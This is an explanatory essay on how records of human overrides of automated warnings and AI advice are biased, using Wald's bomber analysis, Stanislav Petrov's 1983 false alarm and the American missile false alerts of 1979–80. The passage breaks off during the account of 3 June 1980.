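# How the record of human overrides is biased, and how to score it fairly

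## What a record of overrides shows and what it leaves out

Many automated systems let a person make the final decision. A duty officer can disbelieve a missile warning, a doctor can dismiss an alert about a drug, and a judge can release a defendant whom a formula rates as dangerous. Each of these is an override, a decision to act against what an automated system or formula reports or recommends. Going along with the system, whether after thought or by default, is a deferral. People who argue about how much freedom humans should keep to override these systems often cite a track record, a set of past overrides and deferrals from which they draw conclusions about human judgment.

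The most common example in the nuclear version of this argument is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. RIA Novosti (2026), in *Путин напомнил о подвиге ракетчика Петрова, спасшего мир от ядерной войны* ("Putin recalled the feat of the missile officer Petrov, who saved the world from nuclear war"), reported that Vladimir Putin cited the case at a Moscow forum on 1 October 2026. Putin called it "a very convincing example" and argued that events could have gone quite differently with an AI in Petrov's place. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, wrote a day later that people who ask for a "human in the loop" presumably picture someone like Petrov. Arms control scholars have drawn the same lesson for four decades, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. *AI In The Line Of Fire*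 uses three historical close calls to argue for the "irreplaceable role of human judgment".

These arguments all generalize from a few well-known successes. People cite famous rescues as proof that humans should be able to overrule machines, but what would the full record of overrides look like?

### The four cells

A full record includes the times people deferred to the system as well as the times they overrode it. The system is either right or wrong in each case, which gives four cells. The table describes each cell and who tends to record it. The entries on recording are rough generalisations, and practice differs a good deal between fields.

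| | The person defers | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | Nothing happens that anyone would remark on. A computer log may hold it, but nobody writes a report. | The override does harm or makes no difference. Investigators write it up if it ends in an accident or a lawsuit. A small loss usually leaves no trace. |
| **The system is wrong** | The error goes through. Investigators, courts and journalists record it when the damage is visible, often as a fault of the machine. | The person may prevent the harm. Colleagues or journalists tell the story if the danger was dramatic. Routine corrections mostly vanish. |

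A rescue is an override that prevented a harm the system's output would have led to. A harmful override led to a worse outcome than following the system would have. A useless override made no difference beyond the time and attention it took. These labels do not match the cells exactly. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation and picks an equally good drug has made a useless override, and so has an operator who rejects a false reading that a backup system would have caught anyway. An operator who replaces a wrong reading with a worse guess has made a harmful override. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) allows for such cases by classifying AI advice as better than, similar to or worse than what the person would have reached alone, so that some outcomes count as benign, neither appropriate nor undesirable.

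All three labels compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had decided the other way. To say how often overrides help, we also need a denominator, the total number of occasions on which an override could have happened.

Deferrals are easy to forget when the discussion starts from heroes. Keating contrasts Petrov's case with an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI, and military planes were already in the air when the error came to light. This was a deferral to a wrong output, and it became news because it nearly ended very badly. CNN did not explain how the error was found. If a person caught it, the incident also includes a rescue by an unnamed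 person.

Researchers who study AI advice in the laboratory can fill all four cells because they know the right answer on every trial. They use the term appropriate reliance for following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses over-reliance to mean deferring to wrong advice and under-reliance to mean rejecting correct advice. Even so, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that past studies have tended to measure reliance on good outputs and on bad outputs separately.

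*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that sorted every trial into the four cells. Participants' overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. This ratio partly reflects the AI's accuracy. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so someone who overrode it at random would have spoiled three correct answers for every wrong one they fixed. The share of trials on which participants relied on the AI appropriately ran from 61.8% to 66.9%, depending on how the experimenters presented the advice. The better presentations led people to follow the AI more often but did not detectably improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. A participant who deferred on every trial would have scored 75%, higher than any group, but would never have corrected an AI error. Whether that is the better policy depends on how much harm the errors do, which a count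 of right and wrong answers does not measure.

Even in an experiment, error rates may not show which error was more common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out correct. Teams therefore under-relied on the AI in a larger share of the cases where they could have. But the two percentages have different denominators, so we can't tell which error happened more often without knowing how many chances there were for each.

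### Wald's aircraft

Outside the laboratory, the cells fill unevenly. Anyone who studies only the cases that passed some filter, for example because someone remembered, reported or survived them, risks survivorship bias. The usual illustration is the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular version, officers want to put armour where returning bombers have the most bullet holes. Wald tells them to armour the engines, which have few, because planes hit there did not come back.

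In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Casselman found little evidence for this scene. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice on armour. But Casselman's postscript supports the core of the story. W. Allen Wallis, who had worked in the same group as Wald, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald reasoned from the hits that were missing.

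What Wald actually did was to estimate, from the planes that returned, the vulnerability of planes including those that did not. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime memoranda, works through a hypothetical mission. Of 400 planes, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Nobody can inspect the other 41. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought them down and that each hit is as dangerous as the last. Call the chance of surviving a single hit q. The planes that came back with two hits are then a fraction q² of all the planes that took two hits, so dividing their number by q² recovers the whole group, lost planes included. The same step works for every other number of hits. The recovered groups must add up to the 40% of planes that took at least one hit:

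0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.400

The solution is q = 0.85, so a single hit brings down a plane 15% of the time.

Wald then estimates how dangerous a hit is to each part of the plane. In the example, the engines make up 26.9% of the plane's surface but have only 19.3% of the holes on returning planes. If enemy fire lands evenly over the surface, some engine hits are missing from the sample because those planes went down. On that assumption, a hit on the engines has a 39% chance of downing the plane, compared with 5% for a hit on the fuselage, which has more holes than any other part.

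Wald was explicit that the calculation depends on that assumption about where the fire lands. If all the holes on the returning planes are in one area, the enemy may never have hit the other area, or every hit there may have been fatal. Data from returning planes alone cannot show which explanation is right. Wald needed outside knowledge of where bullets strike, which could come from the known spread of the guns or from test firing with dummy bullets. According to CNA, the research organisation that published the reprint, analysts used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

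People who study overrides usually have less information than Wald did. He knew how many planes had set out, but people who cite famous overrides seldom know how many overrides there were, let alone how many deferrals. Wald also knew what had happened to the missing planes, while an override missing from the record could have prevented a disaster, caused one or made no difference.

### An invented record of 1,000 overrides

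Suppose people override a system 1,000 times, and we know that 200 of the overrides are rescues, 300 are harmful and 500 are useless. If only rescues count as successes, the true success rate is 20%.

Journalists like to report rescues, and organisations keep quiet about staff who overruled a machine and made things worse. A public record shaped by these habits might include 90% of the rescues, 10% of the harmful overrides and 2% of the useless ones. Accident records have the opposite bias, because an agency investigates nearly every accident but nobody has to report a problem that a person fixed in time. They might include 10% of the rescues, 90% of the harmful overrides and the same 2% of the useless ones.

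| | True number | In the record when rescues get reported | In the record when harm gets reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Harmful overrides | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Useless overrides | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 300 |
| Rescues as a share of the total | 20% | 82% | 7% |

With the rescue-friendly filter, the apparent success rate is 180 out of 220, or 82%, which is 62 percentage points too high. With the filter reversed, it is 20 out of 300, or about 7%, which is 13 points too low. The people and the machine behaved identically in both cases. Leaving out the useless overrides does not help much. Rescues are actually 40% of the overrides that mattered, but they appear to be 86% in the first record and 7% in the second.

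The recorded ratio of rescues to harmful overrides equals the true ratio multiplied by the reporting rate for rescues and divided by the reporting rate for harmful overrides. Here the true ratio is 2 to 3. The rescue-friendly filter multiplies it by nine, which gives 6 to 1, and the reversed filter divides it by nine, which gives 2 to 27. The size of the record does not affect this distortion, so collecting ten times as many cases through the same filter would produce the same 82%, which would look misleadingly precise.

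A reader cannot work out the true ratio from the recorded ratio of 6 to 1 alone. If both kinds of override were equally likely to be recorded, the true ratio is also 6 to 1 and people are doing very well. If rescues were 20 times as likely to be recorded, the true ratio is 3 to 10. Wald faced the same ambiguity with the bullet holes. In both cases, the solution is to estimate from another source how likely each kind of case is to be recorded.

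Even the true column contains no deferrals, and a list of overrides, however complete, can't show how many dangerous errors people let through. The 200 rescues would be 80% of the dangerous errors if the system made 250 of them, but only 1% if it made 20,000.

### Judging the alternative that nobody saw

The invented example specified which overrides were rescues. In a real case somebody has to judge that, and the judgment can be wrong even when the record is complete. If all 1,000 overrides are on record and a good outcome followed each of the 500 useless ones, reviewers who credit the person whenever things turned out well will count 700 rescues instead of 200, for a success rate of 70%.

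Deciding which overrides to record is therefore a separate problem from judging what would have happened otherwise, and solving one does not solve the other. A hospital that logs every dismissed alert still has to work out what would have happened to each patient if the doctor had followed it. Archives may allow a historian to establish what would have happened if officers had heeded one warning, without showing how many warnings they ignored.

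People also don't always make clear which alternative they have in mind. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, compares Petrov with a hypothetical officer who simply trusted the system. Putin imagined an AI in his place. The counterfactual defined above keeps Petrov and changes only his decision. These comparisons can give different answers, and all of them depend on what people further along the chain would have done next. Knowing how a case ended also affects the judgment, through outcome bias (judging a decision by its result) and hindsight bias (overestimating how foreseeable the result was). In some settings, the outcome of one of the choices can't be observed at all. For example, a court can see whether released defendants commit new crimes, but not whether detained defendants would have done so.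 Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

Laboratory researchers avoid much of this problem by asking for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Under Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses, they look at the trials where only one of the first answer and the advice is correct, and record whether the person switches. They therefore know what the person would have answered without the advice, and whether that answer was correct. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* suggests also randomising whether the AI's advice is better or worse than the human's. An organisation could do that in a training exercise, but hardly with live missile warnings. For most of the overrides that people cite in arguments, nobody wrote down a first answer or had a correct answer to check it against.

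## Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet false alarm of 1983

Almost everything historians know about Petrov's decision comes from interviews he gave years later. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, a senior researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as "virtually nonexistent". Podvig is also a prominent sceptic of the claim that Petrov prevented a war. He relies on Petrov's account of the night and agrees that Petrov judged the alarm correctly, but disputes that a wrong judgement would have led to a missile launch.

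### The night of 26 September

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, commanded the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a military settlement south-west of Moscow. His centre ran Oko ("eye"), a set of satellites that watched the American missile fields. Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they had risen over the horizon, which left leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. Oko could detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, which might give them 30. The military had formally accepted the system only in December 1982. Twelve of its satellites had already failed by the following September, according to a 2022 case study by Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London.

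The satellites flew on long elliptical orbits and viewed the missile fields almost edge-on from about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. At that angle a rising missile shows up against black space, and the atmosphere absorbs most of the sunlight that clouds reflect. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite Cosmos 1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line when the alarm sounded, shortly after midnight in Moscow. Their best guess is that high clouds over Malmstrom reflected a burst of sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. A military inquiry reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting conditions, which is consistent with this explanation.

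A siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system reported four more launches within minutes, and the display changed to "missile attack". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he sat staring at the screen for a few seconds. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, and the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating.

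Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five. Relations with Washington were terrible, but a surprise attack still seemed unlikely to him. He also knew that the warning system was immature, and Chatham House notes that he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. The top reliability rating bothered him too, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure that anything could have passed them all in those conditions.

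The lack of confirmation from other sources is harder to weigh. Podvig writes that the crew checked the picture from the satellite's sensors and could not confirm a launch. Chatham House says that poor weather prevented a visual check. If so, the lack of visual confirmation was hardly evidence of a false alarm. PIR Center, a Russian security think tank, notes that Petrov's account of this part changed over the years. In some interviews he said the rules forbade him to use the screen operators' reports, and in others he said their failure to see a missile helped him decide. Some accounts add that the radars had picked up nothing. But Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on his interview with David Hoffman of the Washington Post. A real missile would not have come within radar range for roughly another ten minutes,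 so an empty radar screen was weak evidence then.

He was far from certain. Thirty years later he told the BBC he thought the odds had been 50-50. In an interview the Sun Journal printed in December 2004, he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

### Whom Petrov told

According to many popular accounts, Petrov kept the alarm to himself. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* states that he decided not to report it to his superiors. The Arms Control Association writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, and Keating repeated in October 2026 that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. The BBC's article states near the start that Petrov decided not to report the alarm, but further down that he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction.

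The better sources agree that Petrov called his commanders. Hoffman interviewed him for the Washington Post in 1999 and again in 2006, and reconstructed the night in *The Dead Hand* (2009). *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells Hoffman's account, in which Petrov told them it was a false alarm. Petrov said the same in the Sun Journal interview, and he told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called two minutes after the alarm. Podvig, who cites both Hoffman's book and the 2006 interview, identifies the recipient as the command centre of the early-warning army, the formation directly above Petrov's. The popular version probably grew out of the true statement that Petrov never reported an attack.

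Petrov could not have hidden the alarm. Podvig writes that the system sent it automatically to the army's command centre, and that it appears to have travelled on through the whole chain to the General Staff. Peace Magazine also reports that an alert had gone to General Staff headquarters before Petrov reached his judgment. But Yevgeny Gavrilin, who served on an inquiry into a false alarm of the highest danger level, recalled that the warning system stopped the false signal before it reached the country's main command posts. His recollections appear in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"; Pozdeev, 2019), a memorial volume on the general who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces. Gavrilin gives no date, but he describes a satellite fault at the boundary between day and night, which matches 1983. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the alarm left Petrov's building without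 his help, but whether it reached the General Staff is less certain.

### How the override became famous

The Soviet military kept the incident secret. Petrov also stayed silent for ten years, because he thought the failure was shameful for the army. In 1993 Yuri Votintsev, a retired commander, described it in memoirs published by a Russian military history journal. Hoffman's newspaper interview followed, and Petrov became famous abroad. He received an award from the Association of World Citizens in 2006 and the Dresden Prize in 2013. A photograph in the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* shows him in May 2007 at an American Minuteman missile site that is now a museum. He died in May 2017, but most newspapers did not report his death until September. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, now lists the alarm. One of the articles it reproduces misdates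 Votintsev's disclosure to 1998.

There is little evidence for the common claim that the army punished Petrov for his decision. RFE/RL reported that his superiors questioned him intensely, praised him and promised a reward that never came, and later reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. Petrov told the BBC that the reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook. According to the Sun Journal, he had not filled it in as events unfolded because he had an intercom in one hand and the telephone to his superiors in the other. He got no further promotion, but he denied that anyone had persecuted him and said that he went on working command shifts. He left the military in 1984 for a technical division that worked on satellites. PIR Center claims that the army discharged him for disclosing the incident, which seems unlikely because he left nine years before the story came out.

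The army had a reason not to celebrate him. In a 2004 interview quoted by Chatham House, Petrov said that if he had received a decoration, somebody else would have had to take the blame, above all the system's designers. Forden and colleagues report that he also believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. Gavrilin's recollections partly support him, if they describe the 1983 inquiry. Gavrilin wrote that for three days and nights the chief designer's representatives tried to blame the crew, while Petrov's commander Votintsev and his officers insisted that the crew had done nothing wrong.

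Because of the secrecy, nobody knows how many other officers made similar calls. Podvig writes that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. On 13 January 1978, while a senior party official was visiting a radar site in the Far East, the site's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. An alarm about a missile attack from China went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Officers at the early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. Like Petrov, they rejected a false attack warning, and they had less time left, but they have received no prizes and nobody has made a film about them. A similar false alarm followed in March 1979, and the United States had its own in the same period.

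### What people use the story for now

In October 2026, Vladimir Putin cited Petrov as an argument for human intuition. According to Safiulina's (2026) report for the Russian outlet Life.ru, *Человек против алгоритма* ("Man against the algorithm"), he conceded that people cannot match a machine's near-instant analysis, but said they have instinct and can make unobvious decisions that turn out to be the only right ones. The tone was very different in PIR Center's article of about 2020, which described the night as "an ordinary routine moment" and complaints that Russia forgot its hero as propaganda.

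Much of Petrov's reasoning was explicit, although he also spoke of a funny feeling in his gut. An engineer could have turned some of that reasoning into a rule. Chatham House concedes that programmers could build the number of missiles to expect into a warning algorithm, but argues that they can't foresee every situation of this kind. It concludes that humans must keep oversight of such systems and that commanders should encourage duty officers to think creatively about them. This is a better argument for human control than intuition, because Petrov knew about weaknesses in the system that it had no way to represent.

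Keating is more sceptical of human oversight. He cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Podvig's work suggests a different problem with taking Petrov as the model. He considers the policy of not launching on a warning perhaps the most important factor that reduced Soviet nuclear dangers. If he is right, putting a human at the console without the slow procedure behind him would leave out the more important safeguard.

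### Would a confirmed alarm have led to war?

People who think war was close point to the fear and mistrust in Moscow. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence had been running Operation RYaN, a search for signs of an American first strike, and its often inflated reports added to the fear. Chatham House argues that this mistrust made the warning more credible than usual. It says that, with both arsenals near hair-trigger alert, the false alarm "could very easily" have ended in nuclear war. The BBC called retaliation almost certain in that climate.

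They also argue that another officer would have confirmed the attack. Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was sick. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert who knew him, believed Petrov's training had not conditioned him to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final. Petrov said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He told the BBC they were lucky that he was on shift that night.

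Petrov was guessing about colleagues who never faced the same test. One earlier episode suggests that Soviet officers were less obedient to machines than he thought. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, officers at all but one recognised the mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. The comparison is loose, because an order to raise readiness isn't an attack warning, but this is one of the few Soviet cases where we know the number of chances to override the system as well as the number of overrides.

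Podvig has argued since 2022 that the alarm was not a close call, partly because Petrov sat low in the hierarchy. Above him were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, where officers could assess the alarm for themselves and knew that the system was unreliable. Podvig finds no evidence that they were ready to treat this alarm as a real attack, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false whatever Petrov said. PIR Center goes further, citing the retired general Vasily Lata. It says Petrov's job was only to report the alarm, and that the main warning centre would then have checked it against other sensors. That would make his opinion less important, but Forden and colleagues describe Petrov's centre as responsible for validating satellite warnings, so his exact duties remain in dispute.

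Even if everyone had believed the alarm, the Soviet Union could not have launched immediately. Podvig explains that in peacetime its system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The General Staff's duty officer first had to set up a conference call with the political and military leadership. If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only after that would the leaders decide whether to launch, and they might have dismissed a single explosion as an accident.

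Soviet planners had practical reasons to wait. They had no radars far enough forward to give them much warning, and they expected enough of their missiles to survive an attack for a devastating reply. In the early 1980s they were moving towards firing back during an attack, though still after the first explosions. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," Podvig told Korducki.

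The layers above Petrov are well attested, and in 1978 one of them did stop a false alarm. The claim about detonations is mainly evidence about procedure, which is an imperfect guide to what frightened people do. Podvig himself says that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, though he considers that option extremely risky and says the leadership had good reason to avoid it. He also says there is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting, but he calls the record fragmentary. Still, Chatham House accepts that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack, not on warning, and it describes the danger Petrov averted as a possible preliminary command. Its account of the procedure is therefore much closer to Podvig's than its statement that a war could very easily have followed would suggest.

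### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose Petrov had confirmed the attack. Four more things would have had to happen for the Soviet Union to launch its missiles. Giving each step its own probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened, makes it easier to see where the disagreement lies. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance of war. The numbers in this table are invented. One column roughly follows Podvig's view, another follows the view that war was close, and the third shows how high the probabilities would need to be to make war nearly certain.

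| Step, given all the steps before it | Podvig's view | War was close | Near-certain war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two intermediate command centres pass the alarm on as real | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| The General Staff accepts it and calls the leaders | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| The leaders send the preliminary command | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| They order a launch before any warhead explodes | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
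| **Chance of war** | **0.0005** | **0.324** | **0.96** |

These numbers put the chance of war at 1 in 2,000 on Podvig's view and about 1 in 3 on the alarmed view. Neither supports the flat statement that Petrov saved the world, which requires the probability of every link to be close to one. Four links at 0.9 each give a 66% chance of war, and four at 0.8 give 41%. Being 95% sure that war would have followed requires links averaging almost 99%, and nobody has evidence that strong about what the Politburo would have done, since it never met.

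Petrov deserves a great deal of credit even on the smaller estimate. If a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people, another invented figure, a 1 in 2,000 chance of war amounts to 50,000 expected deaths. On the alarmed view, it is 32.4 million. Strictly, the benefit of his call is the difference between these figures and the expected deaths after the report he actually made, but that report presumably left very little chance of war. So a person can believe that Petrov's override almost certainly changed nothing and also that his phone call was among the most valuable anyone made that year, because it had a small chance of preventing a war.

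The last row matters most because it accounts for a factor of 50 in the overall 648-fold difference between the two views. If Podvig accepted the alarmed view's numbers for the first three steps and kept his own for the fourth, the chance of war would still be only about 1 in 150. Arguments about tension in 1983 or about Petrov's colleagues therefore do little to settle the question without evidence that Soviet leaders would have launched before an explosion.

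Uncertainty about which view is right, however, raises the estimated chance of war, even for someone who finds Podvig's argument very persuasive. Someone who is 90% confident in Podvig's column and gives the alarmed column the remaining 10% should put the chance of war at 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.324, or about 3.3%, far above the 1 in 2,000 in Podvig's column. Nearly all of that 3.3% comes from the alarmed column, which this person thinks is probably wrong.

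The layers in such a chain depend on one another. Once two command centres have called an alarm genuine, the General Staff has more reason to believe it, and a general fear of attack would affect all of them at once. The probabilities in the table are therefore conditional. The chain also covers only one route to war. A preliminary command sent in error would have given a reserve command post the authority to launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. This would have removed a safeguard even if nobody launched that night.

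The figures are also for a scenario in which Petrov confirmed the attack. Anyone estimating how much it mattered that he was on shift instead of a colleague has to multiply them by the chance that the colleague would have confirmed it. If that chance was one half, all the results are halved.

### If the attack had been real

By his own account, Petrov might have been dismissing a real attack, and a fair score has to include that possibility. How much harm that mistake would have done depends on the same question about Soviet doctrine.

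If the Soviet Union intended to launch on warning, losing the satellites' warning could have been very serious. Their whole value was the extra quarter of an hour they gave the leaders, who would otherwise have had to wait for the radars and then decide within minutes, with their silos about to come under fire. Under a policy of firing back during the attack, the loss would have been smaller but still serious, because the preliminary command had to go out before anyone could launch. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space Based Early Warning System*, called the warning satellites vital to this option, though he now gives them a smaller role. If the plan was to absorb the attack and retaliate with what was left, a late warning would have mattered much less. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15% of mobile missile launchers were assumed to survive an attack,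 but these were still assumed to be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

The doctrine under which Petrov is most likely to have saved the world is therefore also the one under which dismissing the alarm was most dangerous for his own side. On Podvig's account, either mistake would have been less dangerous, because later checks would probably have caught a false alarm that Petrov had confirmed, and could also have caught a real attack that he had dismissed, once the radars detected the warheads.

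The five reported missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, but they might have killed the leadership before it sent the preliminary command, without which the reserve command post would have had no authority to launch. Petrov's dismissal of the alarm would therefore have mattered most in a surprise strike on Moscow, which was also the kind of attack for which five missiles might have seemed enough.

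The harm from dismissing a real attack is hard to compare with the deaths in a war. Retaliation would not have brought back anyone the American warheads had killed, and it would have killed a great many Americans. Soviet planners valued the ability to retaliate mostly because it deterred an attack. A single mistaken phone call could not undo that deterrence, though a habit of dismissing alarms might. Let D be the number of deaths a planner would have considered as bad as dismissing a real attack, and let B be the expected deaths from confirming a false alarm. If p is the chance that the attack is real, dismissing the alarm is better when p × D is less than (1 − p) × B.

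At the 50-50 odds Petrov remembered, dismissing the alarm was right only if D was smaller than B. With Podvig's invented probabilities, B is only 50,000, so dismissing it is hard to defend unless a late warning would have done the Soviet side little harm. But even odds were probably far too pessimistic, since earlier alarms had been false, the system was new, and five missiles made little sense as a first strike. If the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000, dismissing the alarm was right for any D up to about 50 million.

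Petrov could also have told his superiors how unsure he was. Instead, according to the Sun Journal, he reported in a firm voice that there was no attack, so they had to weigh a judgment that sounded much more certain than it was.

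## The American missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

We have no count of comparable decisions to set beside Petrov's, but the American warning system is better documented. In June 1980, after computers twice in one week reported Soviet missiles that did not exist, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), counts how often American officers had conferred about a possible missile launch since January 1979. The count includes thousands of warnings that came to nothing and that no journalist would have written about.

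### How a warning moved up

Four command posts shared responsibility for judging a warning. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, received data from every warning satellite and radar. It sent its analysis to the other three: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland. Those three also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, so their officers could check part of NORAD's analysis against the sensor data.

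The lowest level of alarm was a missile display conference, in which duty officers at the four posts compared what they saw. The satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, but other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. Most of these conferences were routine and dealt with events that were clearly no threat, or with odd readings after someone had moved or adjusted a sensor. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started early steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brought in the president. A 1977 White House table, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, shows that a "medium" or "high" assessment from NORAD was supposed to trigger a missile attack conference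 immediately.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers saw a possible threat in about 4% of the missile display conferences, and there was one threat assessment conference for every 37 possible threats.

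All the routine conferences followed a real physical signal or a change to the sensors. The senators most needed a count of the times when computers and communications equipment produced false data with no outside cause, but NORAD kept no record of these errors before June 1980. Its spokesmen told the senators that such errors might happen two or three times a year. Hart and Goldwater don't make clear whether any of these errors are among the 147.

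### Three alarms before June 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, listened to the threat assessment conference. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. Technically, Odom wrote, the Pentagon duty officer should have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. The officer considered it but did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

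This officer disbelieved a machine and also departed from the procedure, which makes the case a better example of human discretion than most. It is far less famous than Petrov's. Hart and Goldwater gave the alarm one sentence, which doesn't mention the officer's choice, and the National Security Archive did not publicise Odom's memo until 2022, in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. Two days after the alarm, *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) reported that a falling space object was looking less likely as the cause, but a year later the senators concluded that the radar had picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

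On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. Most retellings attribute the alarm to a training tape that somebody loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. They had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

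Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the alarm to Carter in a memorandum that Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the warning didn't match the data from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected nothing. In under six minutes the threat assessment conference had judged the warning false. By then air defence fighters had scrambled and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

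Sources also disagree about what NORAD concluded after eight minutes. According to a headline in the National Security Archive's 2020 update, it concluded that an attack "was underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that it concluded *no* attack was underway, which fits the other evidence much better.

Brown, defending his own department, praised a design that put human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes". The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of documents, includes Carter's handwritten reply that this was a serious mistake and that Brown should have told him at once. At the White House, Brzezinski's deputy called the memorandum an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said nobody could work out from it what had happened.

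The threat assessment conference of March 1980 concerned real missiles, which Soviet forces had launched from near the Kuril Islands for troop training. The projected path of one could have reached Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, once the officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) thought the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to convene it.

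### The night of 3 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts so that they could tell whether the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in a device that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed an attack.

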